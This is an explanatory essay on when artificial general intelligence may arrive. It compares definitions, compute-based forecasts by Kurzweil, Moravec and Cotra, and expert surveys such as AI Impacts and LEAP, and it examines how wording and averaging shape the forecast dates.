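# When True Artificial Intelligence Will Arrive, and Whether Other Technology Could Replicate Independently Without It

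## The question, and what counts as true artificial intelligence

True artificial intelligence, now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine with the general range of human mental abilities, unlike a program that only plays chess or filters spam. Predictions of its arrival by researchers, company leaders and forecasters range from "already" to "never". A related question is whether computer technology could come to copy itself and evolve without people even if no such machine existed.

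Steven Novella, an American neurologist and science writer, raised the two questions together in his blog post *Memes and the Singularity* (3 August 2009). He asked, "what if true AI is much farther in the future than many futurists imagine?", and then, "Will sophisticated non-AI information technology ever be truly independent of humanity?"

Novella chiefly had in mind the futurist Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who holds that information builds on information at an accelerating rate, and that artificial intelligence and nanotechnology will bring this process to a tipping point he calls the singularity. The post was prompted by an article by Susan Blackmore, a British psychologist who studies memes, the ideas and habits that people copy from one another. She argued that a new kind of copied information was appearing after genes and memes, one that machines would copy, vary and select among themselves.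 Novella saw that both were predicting technology that builds on itself without direct human involvement. Kurzweil's prediction depends on true AI, but Blackmore's might not, and Novella wondered whether computer viruses could already evolve without either AI or human brains. So even if true AI is a long way off, Blackmore's prediction could come true early, provided that ordinary software is enough.

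### How to read a forecast

A forecast needs a defined event, a probability and a date. "AI by 2030" has only the date, so it can't be checked. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some for the probability that machines would reach a milestone within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and others for the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The median forecast is the date at which the averaged curve reaches 50%, which was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task.

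When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely single year, which statisticians call the mode, falls before the median. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for example, Eli Lifland gave the full automation of coding a 10% chance of happening by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. That places 40% of the probability in the five years before the median, or about 8% a year, and another 40% in the fifty-odd years after it, or less than 1% a year. Forecasts of this kind have a long tail because there is a limit to how early an event can happen but none to how late.

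Some newspapers have confused the mode of a forecast with its median. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI development, published a scenario called AI 2027. The year in the title was a mode, while Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. When the group released new figures some months later, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new median, which made the delay look larger than it was. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists *The Guardian* and *The Independent* among them.

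Forecasts also depend on conditions that headlines can easily omit. Grace and colleagues told respondents to the 2047 question to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Combining the two figures gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rather than 50%.

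### The definitions now in use

Defining true artificial intelligence is harder than predicting when it will arrive. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese-language history of the term AGI, a group of researchers planned a book in 2001 on machines with the full range of human intelligence. At the time, people applied "artificial intelligence" to almost any clever program. The group tried "Real AI" as a title and dropped it. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence", unaware that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997. There is still no agreed definition, which *Pathways to AGI* (2026) attributes partly to the companies that sell the models, since many of the definitions come from them and reflect what their own products do best.

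Forecasts about AI may refer to different stages. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products and work, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

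Grace and colleagues asked about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked about *full automation of labour*, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. The median forecasts for the two events are about seventy years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the events should therefore fall close together. Grace and colleagues do not know why, though they suspect that some respondents considered adoption when answering the question about occupations. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe full automation of labour as requiring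 economic deployment. They also use a weaker definition of HLMI, from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which machines need only do most professions as well as a typical human. A forecast date for HLMI is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the forecaster was given.

The forecasting site Metaculus defines general AI by a set of tests. In its question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a single software system must pass a two-hour Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to expose it as a machine, with images and audio files allowed as well as text. It must also assemble a model car by controlling a robot, answer questions correctly across many fields, and solve programming problems. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that the robotics requirement makes the list too strict for anyone who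 cares about office work or science. It also finds the list too loose, because it includes no long projects or original discoveries, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) when AGI would arrive. The panel includes AI specialists and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that it exists, so the panellists are partly forecasting when experts will change their minds.

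The AI Futures Project has largely given up the term AGI in favour of narrower milestones. One is the *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) briefly defines this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group's more exact test, from December 2025, uses "research taste", the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Using 1% of a company's computing power, a SAR must match the research taste of a staff on which every researcher is as good as the best one, and it must be able to take over all the coding. Another milestone, *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI), is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The test is whether, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare,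 the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

| Milestone | What the machine must match or beat | Physical work | Limit on cost | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Human workers at every task | Required | Cheaper than people | Not required |
| Full automation of labour | Human workers in every occupation | Required | Cheaper than people | Not required |
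| Metaculus general AI | A set of tests that some humans can complete | Required (model car) | None | Not required |
| LEAP's AGI | 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical jobs | Not required | Five times the cost of human labour | Not required, but it must be on sale |
| SAR | The best human AI researchers | Not required | A fixed share of one company's computing power | Not required |
| TED-AI | Top experts at virtually all tasks | Not required | A fixed share of US computing power for AI | Not required |

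None of the six definitions depends on whether employers use the machine. Slow uptake in offices and factories is therefore not evidence that a forecast of HLMI or TED-AI has failed, though it would count against a forecast of economic change. The definitions differ most on physical work, since a world with TED-AI could still need human plumbers but a world with HLMI could not.

### A hard case

A system that could prove famous theorems but could not run a household or learn a job over several months would not be HLMI, because cooking and cleaning are tasks. For the same reason, it would not amount to full automation of labour. It might still meet the Metaculus criteria, since none of them involves a household and a two-hour conversation cannot test what a system would remember after two months. Whether it passed would probably depend on whether it could assemble the model car.

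LEAP's definition excludes housework, so the difficulty in meeting it is learning on the job. Much of a good employee's value comes from knowledge of particular clients, colleagues and past decisions, which a newcomer learns over months. A system that retained nothing from one day to the next would probably fall behind strong professionals on more than a tenth of their tasks. The TED-AI test is a little easier because it allows three months of preparation, when engineers could build in some of what the system could not learn for itself.

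SAR is the milestone that the theorem-prover could most plausibly reach. In a December 2025 AI Futures Project post written with Lifland, Kokotajlo said that current methods may be limited by their lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use, and by the large amount of data that training needs. He was not sure that either problem had to be solved to speed up AI research, since big stores of files and regular model updates might compensate. If neither does, a machine could replace the world's best AI researchers and still be unable to do a housekeeper's job.

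Other definitions rule the system out more directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has used AGI to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, explicitly including complex projects that last months. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare machines with a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities drawn from a standard psychological model of human intelligence, so strength in mathematics can raise the score only to a limited extent. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps.

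*AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows. Huxiu adds that Astra can invent its own notation for an unfamiliar environment but then discards it, so it accumulates nothing from one task to the next. The same article describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too freely and lost $62,000 in the first four months.

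### Whether AGI is already here

Some researchers think true artificial intelligence already exists. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California, San Diego. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that existing systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", once people make fair comparisons and stop favouring specifically human forms of intelligence. Company leaders have made similar claims. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has suggested that some current models already reach a kind of AGI, and pointed to the coding ability of the company's model, Claude. After the release of Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the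 AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived.

This argument has some merit. No human could meet the HLMI standard, since nobody does every job well, and a person who cannot wire a house or prove a theorem is still generally intelligent. If the standard is the breadth of one ordinary adult's abilities, today's language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) exceed it in many fields.

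Company leaders' statements are weaker than the academic argument. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold. Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, and 62.7% with the standard set-up. ARC Prize, which ran the test, called this important progress but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The gap between the two scores also leaves it unclear whether the AGI label should apply to the model alone or to the model together with the software around it.

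*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes much further and argues that AGI is impossible. It rejects the argument that, because brains are physical systems, a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does. It also denies that rising benchmark scores are evidence of general ability, and the office-workflow score suggests that this second point has merit. But the impossibility argument would not by itself settle when a machine will pass the tests for SAR or TED-AI, because those tests concern the work a machine gets done, whatever kind of intelligence it uses.

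Chen and colleagues have a good case, then, if general intelligence means breadth in conversation and reasoning. Their case is weaker if it means reaching the milestones in the table. Forecasters on Metaculus still treated their version as a future event in December 2026, and Lifland and colleagues described SAR as likely to come in 2027.

### What "non-AI" means when AI is partial

As of December 2026, the best systems are agents that use software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Astra can work for days at several kinds of job and produces mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had in the past, and guessed that most of the speed-up came from AI's own help. These systems still struggle with long, loosely specified office work.

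Novella's question did not allow for machines like these. In 2009 it was natural to imagine that people would have either true AI or only ordinary software. Learned systems that fall short of the full human range, or partial AI, now fall between the two, so "non-AI information technology" has a strict and a loose reading. The strict reading covers only technology without a learned model, such as computer worms, programs that evolve by mutation and selection, and blockchains. The loose reading covers everything short of true AI, including language models.

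Novella's words support both readings. His example of computer viruses fits the strict one. The order of his sentences favours the loose one, because he first supposes that true AI is far off and then asks what technology could do in the meantime, and that technology turned out to include language models. On the strict reading, the answer hardly depends on forecasts of AGI, because a computer worm is the same sort of thing whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2116. On the loose reading, the answer can change with each new model and also depends on the definition of AGI. Under the view of Chen and colleagues, language models already fall outside the non-AI class, which leaves only worms and similar programs. If the standard is HLMI instead, even a SAR stays in that class as long as people still do at least one task better or more cheaply.

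## Forecasts from the growth of computing power

One of the oldest ways to forecast when true AI will arrive is to estimate the computing power of the human brain, then use the growth rate of computing power to project when computers will match it. Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this kind, predicting human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

### Kurzweil's method

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

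Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing this way partly because engineers use computers to design better computers. In his simplest model, computing power per dollar is proportional to what engineers know, and their knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so both grow exponentially. Spending on computers also grows exponentially, and adding this to the model makes the growth rate itself rise. He also argued that a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He thought engineers would run out of ways to shrink transistors by 2019 and would turn to three-dimensional circuits.

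To estimate the brain's computation, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He used a slightly lower figure in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. According to the book's mathematical appendix, *Singularity is Near Appendix*, about 10^16 calculations per second is enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does, though simulating every neuron and connection would take more.

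The crossing point then follows from the formula for exponential growth:

C(t) = C0 × 2^(t/T)

Here C0 is the computation that $1,000 buys at the start, C(t) is what it buys t years later, and T is the doubling time in years. Kurzweil's fitted curve gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000. His figure for the brain is 8 million times larger, which is about 23 doublings. At one doubling a year, $1,000 buys the equivalent of a brain in 2023, the date Kurzweil gave.

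The formula also shows why he was not worried about errors in the brain estimate. If the brain does a thousand times more computation than he thought, computers need about ten more doublings (2^10 is 1,024), which take ten years if T is one year and 15 if T is 18 months. An error in T can change the date more because it affects every doubling. The same 23 doublings last until about 2034 if T is 18 months and until 2046 if T is two years.

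Kurzweil accepted that powerful hardware would not be intelligent by itself. He expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain's design, and argued that brain scanners were improving exponentially too. He also predicted that computers would learn to read during the 2010s and could then work through all the world's literature. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument by a group that studies AI forecasts, explains that he expected both hardware and software to be ready by the end of the 2020s, so that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. He calculated the hardware date but never worked out how many years the software would take, so 2029 also depends on his judgement about the progress of brain science.

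Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, comes from a second calculation. He estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second. By the early 2030s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world to be spending $1 trillion a year on computers, so each year's new machines would match the computing power of all human brains. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26, making each year's new machines a billion times as powerful as all human brains. The date therefore depends on the threshold Kurzweil chose, and AI Impacts finds no clear reason for setting it at a billion, or for thinking that the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough.

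Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claims that by 2029 AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it. Taken literally, the 2029 claim goes well beyond passing a Turing test and is close to HLMI, except that the machine need not be cheaper than a person.

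### Moravec and Vinge

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina instead of counting the brain's connections. The retina detects edges and movement, and so do robot vision programs, so he could compare the two directly. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he calculated that the retina makes a million detections ten times a second and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each, or a billion instructions per second in total. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions per second. He expected $1,000 computers to reach this speed in the 2020s.

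Moravec's figure is 200 times lower than Kurzweil's from 2001 because Moravec assumed efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons rather than single neurons. The two men still arrived at similar dates, because if computing power doubles every year, it grows 200-fold in less than eight years.

Moravec's earlier forecasts had been much bolder. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he described how they had changed:

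| When he made the forecast | Operations per second to match the brain | Who would pay, or for what machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
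| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Over this time, his estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, which adds about seven doublings to the computing power needed per dollar. The budget fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, which adds more than twenty. At 18 months each, these doublings take about 40 years and explain most of the change from the mid-1980s to 2030. Moravec's dates moved mainly because nobody funded the big project, and much less because he had underestimated the brain.

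Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if *superhuman* intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. He based this prediction largely on the steady improvement of hardware, and did not settle on an estimate of the brain's computing power. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop had agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that single neurons might do far more than people assumed, in which case computers could be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain.

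If computing power doubles every 18 months, growing by ten orders of magnitude would take about 50 years. But Vinge thought that if that much growth were needed, the singularity might never happen, because chips would become too complex for people to design without intelligent machines, and hardware would stop improving before such machines existed. He also expected the software to be difficult to write, so that thinking machines would appear only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains.

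### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's main objection to Kurzweil was the software problem. He and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument that human-level software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. Allen thought scientists had barely begun to understand the brain and would have to progress far faster to finish by 2045.

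He expected progress to slow down because of what he called the complexity brake. The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, so each further step takes more work. If this is right, the feedback in Kurzweil's model fails for brain science even if it works for chips. Better computers and scanners would produce more data, but scientists' understanding would not keep up.

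Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the book. He denied that anyone would have to understand the brain piece by piece. To model a pancreas, scientists need to understand one kind of cell and how its many copies work together, and he thought much of the brain was repetitive in the same way. He also pointed out that software had been improving exponentially, and on some problems faster than hardware.

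Kurzweil's evidence for the brain's simplicity was the size of the genome. In an earlier reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, published in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he put the relevant information at 23 million bytes, less than the size of Microsoft Word. The brain's wiring contains about a million times more information, so he concluded that the genome specifies a fairly simple starting design and that the brain then organises itself through experience and partly random growth.

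The genome argument is weaker than it looks. The genome's size limits the length of the instructions for growing a brain, but short instructions can still be very hard to work out, especially when they only take effect inside a living cell. Allen's complexity brake applies mainly to the first route on his list. Engineers built today's language models by a method closest to the third, training large networks on text without a detailed theory of the brain. Kurzweil had also put most of his hopes on copying the brain, but his remark about computers reading the world's literature turned out to describe well how language models learn.

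### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that updated the method for machine learning. She estimated when a developer could afford to train something like a brain, whereas Kurzweil and Moravec had estimated when a computer could run one. The computing needed to run such a program is measured in operations per second, and the computing needed to train it is measured in total operations over the weeks or months in which it learns. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations. The focus on training also answers part of Allen's objection, because training produces skills that no programmer has to understand or write.

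Cotra forecast *transformative AI*, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much training this would take, so she made several estimates, which she called anchors, by comparison with biology. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives these central values and weights. All of them assume the algorithms of 2020.

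| Anchor | What Cotra compared the training with | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation of one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
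| Neural network, long horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low.

The three neural-network anchors differ in their *effective horizon length*, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network has made it better or worse. Each result comes almost at once for a network that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that learns to run a company. The second network would need far more computation to learn from the same number of results. Cotra considered the effective horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

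She then estimated when a developer could afford the training. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Multiplied together, the three trends give the growth in *effective compute*, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

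Cotra's model put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that the median was 2040 under her most aggressive assumptions and 2090 under her most conservative ones.

These dates are now mainly of historical interest. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, chiefly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative. She has kept moving her forecasts earlier, and by early 2026 she found even those from that January too cautious. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

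The larger correction came when John Crox compared the assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements, as Scott Alexander describes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its AGI forecast moved to 2030.

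The forecast arrival date depends heavily on the growth rate of effective compute, which has to increase roughly 3 × 10^11-fold from GPT-3 to reach the medium-horizon anchor. That takes about 21 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, giving an arrival in 2041, or 11 years at 10.7-fold, giving 2031. Cotra's own median was later than 2041 because she gave weight to higher anchors and expected growth to slow.

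Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra had assumed they would improve by about 30% a year, but the measured figure was about 200%. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress because transformative AI would be a harder problem. Alexander argues that the study was a poor guide because researchers had already found most of the easy gains on that task, while there was still a lot to improve in training the most advanced models. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

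### How much computation is enough

Forecasters have been fairly good at predicting how much computing power developers will have. Cotra and Davidson closely predicted both spending and the price of computation several years before most of today's data centres existed. Sarma and colleagues count computing trends among the few inputs to AI forecasts with real predictive value, because these trends follow from the economics of hardware. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's model partly because he expected a new kind of AI to make its calculations irrelevant. By early 2026 Alexander saw no sign of this new kind of AI, although Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI well before 2050.

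The trends cannot show how much computation is enough. Cotra's anchors run from 10^28 to 10^41, and the evidence from biology does not clearly favour any of them. Alexander replies that this matters less than it seems, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast. This shows that the average is stable, but every anchor could still be wrong in the same direction if the brain is a poor guide to what machines need. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the requirement was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

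Fast growth in effective compute reduces the uncertainty in years. At 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would take 23 years to get from the lowest anchor to the highest, and at 10.7-fold it would take less than 13. This holds only while growth continues, which depends on chips, power and money. If growth slowed sharply, an error of a few orders of magnitude could again shift the forecast by decades.

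More recent models still use trends in computing power but replace the biological comparisons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project estimates the effective compute needed to automate coding from METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. Forecasters still have to estimate this threshold, but they can now check it against what AI systems do as they improve.

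## Forecasts from surveys and forecasting panels

Some forecasters ask people who know the field instead of calculating when machines will have enough computing power. AI Impacts runs a large, long-running series of surveys of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel and the website Metaculus collect dates from other groups, including people chosen for their skill at forecasting. The median dates for something like true AI run from 2033 to 2116, partly because people have different views about AI and partly because of how the organisers word the questions and combine the answers.

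### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

AI Impacts invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences to take its surveys. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues widened the list from two conferences to five and added a journal. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, estimated years for set probabilities, and the other half estimated probabilities for set periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI.

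The two versions of the question gave different dates, though they should have given the same one. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers. Among respondents asked for a number of years, the median answer was a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. Among those asked for a probability, the median was 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. After Grace and colleagues combined the answers within each group, the forecast reached 50% at 17 years for the first group and 34 years for the second. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between about 2040 and about 2057.

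Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. This curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can match two answers exactly but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. For example, one respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. When he used more flexible curves that matched all three answers, the overall result barely changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

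The next step, averaging the curves, makes more difference. For each year, Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities. If one researcher thinks HLMI is 90% likely by 2047 and another thinks it 10% likely, the average is 50%, although neither believes the chances are even. In the survey, 15% of respondents gave HLMI a chance of 10% or less within 40 years, and another 15% gave it 95% or more. The published chart has a narrow band around the average curve, which shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. Adamczewski worries that casual readers may mistake it for agreement.

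Other ways of averaging have their own problems:

- **The mean number of years.** A few people gave enormous numbers, so the mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years.
- **The geometric mean of the odds.** This method takes extreme answers more seriously. The ordinary mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and it falls only to about 5% if the first person says 0.1% instead. The geometric mean falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But the method breaks down when people answer 0% or 100%, as many did.
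- **The median probability for each year.** This avoids both problems, but it makes the group look more certain, with later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. Adamczewski used it, though he had very little confidence that it was better than the mean.

### The results since 2016

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a smaller survey from 2012 and 2013. Their median respondent gave even odds of HLMI by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. They used a weaker definition of HLMI, so these dates are not directly comparable with the later ones from AI Impacts:

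| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The date for full automation of labour moved 28 years later between the first two surveys, then 48 years earlier between the last two. Sarma and colleagues take the recent shift seriously because prediction markets and computing models moved in the same direction. Surveying more conferences does not explain the shift, since respondents from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to everyone else.

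Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks in both 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry and writing simple programs, and the expected dates came forward by one year on average, compared with 13 years for HLMI. Of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and it may have changed researchers' views of how far current methods could go more than their views of nearer milestones.

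AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The full title ends with "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that expectations had moved earlier again. According to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median respondent to this survey expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

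### Why tasks and occupations give such different dates

The forecast gap between HLMI and full automation of labour, which should arrive close together, was 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, so the large gap is not limited to one survey.

Grace and colleagues told only the HLMI respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those asked about full automation of labour may have allowed for wars or bans on AI. But in the 2023 results, HLMI has a slightly better than even chance by 2051, while full automation of labour has only a 20% chance. If these are the same event, respondents must have been extremely pessimistic, seeing at least a 60% chance of a disaster halting AI progress by 2051.

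The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. People in the occupations group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and give a date for it. They therefore had a very hard case in mind when they reached the question about all occupations. The HLMI respondents weren't first asked to think of a hard case and may have pictured typical tasks, even though the definition covers every task. AI Impacts could test this by asking some HLMI respondents to name the hardest task first.

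80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even after machines could do every task better. The instructions told them to ignore such cases, but some apparently did not. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents who thought full automation of labour almost impossible and another who thought it almost certain. The HLMI answers did not split this way. A disagreement about what machines will be able to do should have appeared in both sets of answers, so the split probably reflects two readings of the question about occupations.

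The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls the survey "full of contradictions", but another result favours the earlier date, for HLMI, over the later one, for full automation of labour. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. At the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation of labour. This support is weak because a single area could reach human level long before machines can do everything.

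Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of the same question and weights them equally. His combined forecast is 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. No respondent answered this combined question, but reporting a single result stops readers from choosing the date they prefer. Of seven academic articles he found that cited either date, six gave only the HLMI date. AI Impacts had already admitted, in *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), that leaving out the answers about occupations biased its headline figure.

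Wording seems to affect researchers' answers about risks less than their answers about dates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of a question about human extinction or similarly bad outcomes each produced a median probability of 5% or 10%.

### LEAP and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its LEAP panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It reports that the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming that it arrives before 2100. Experts gave that assumption an 80% chance of being true, so the probabilities without it are roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, and the median arrival date falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

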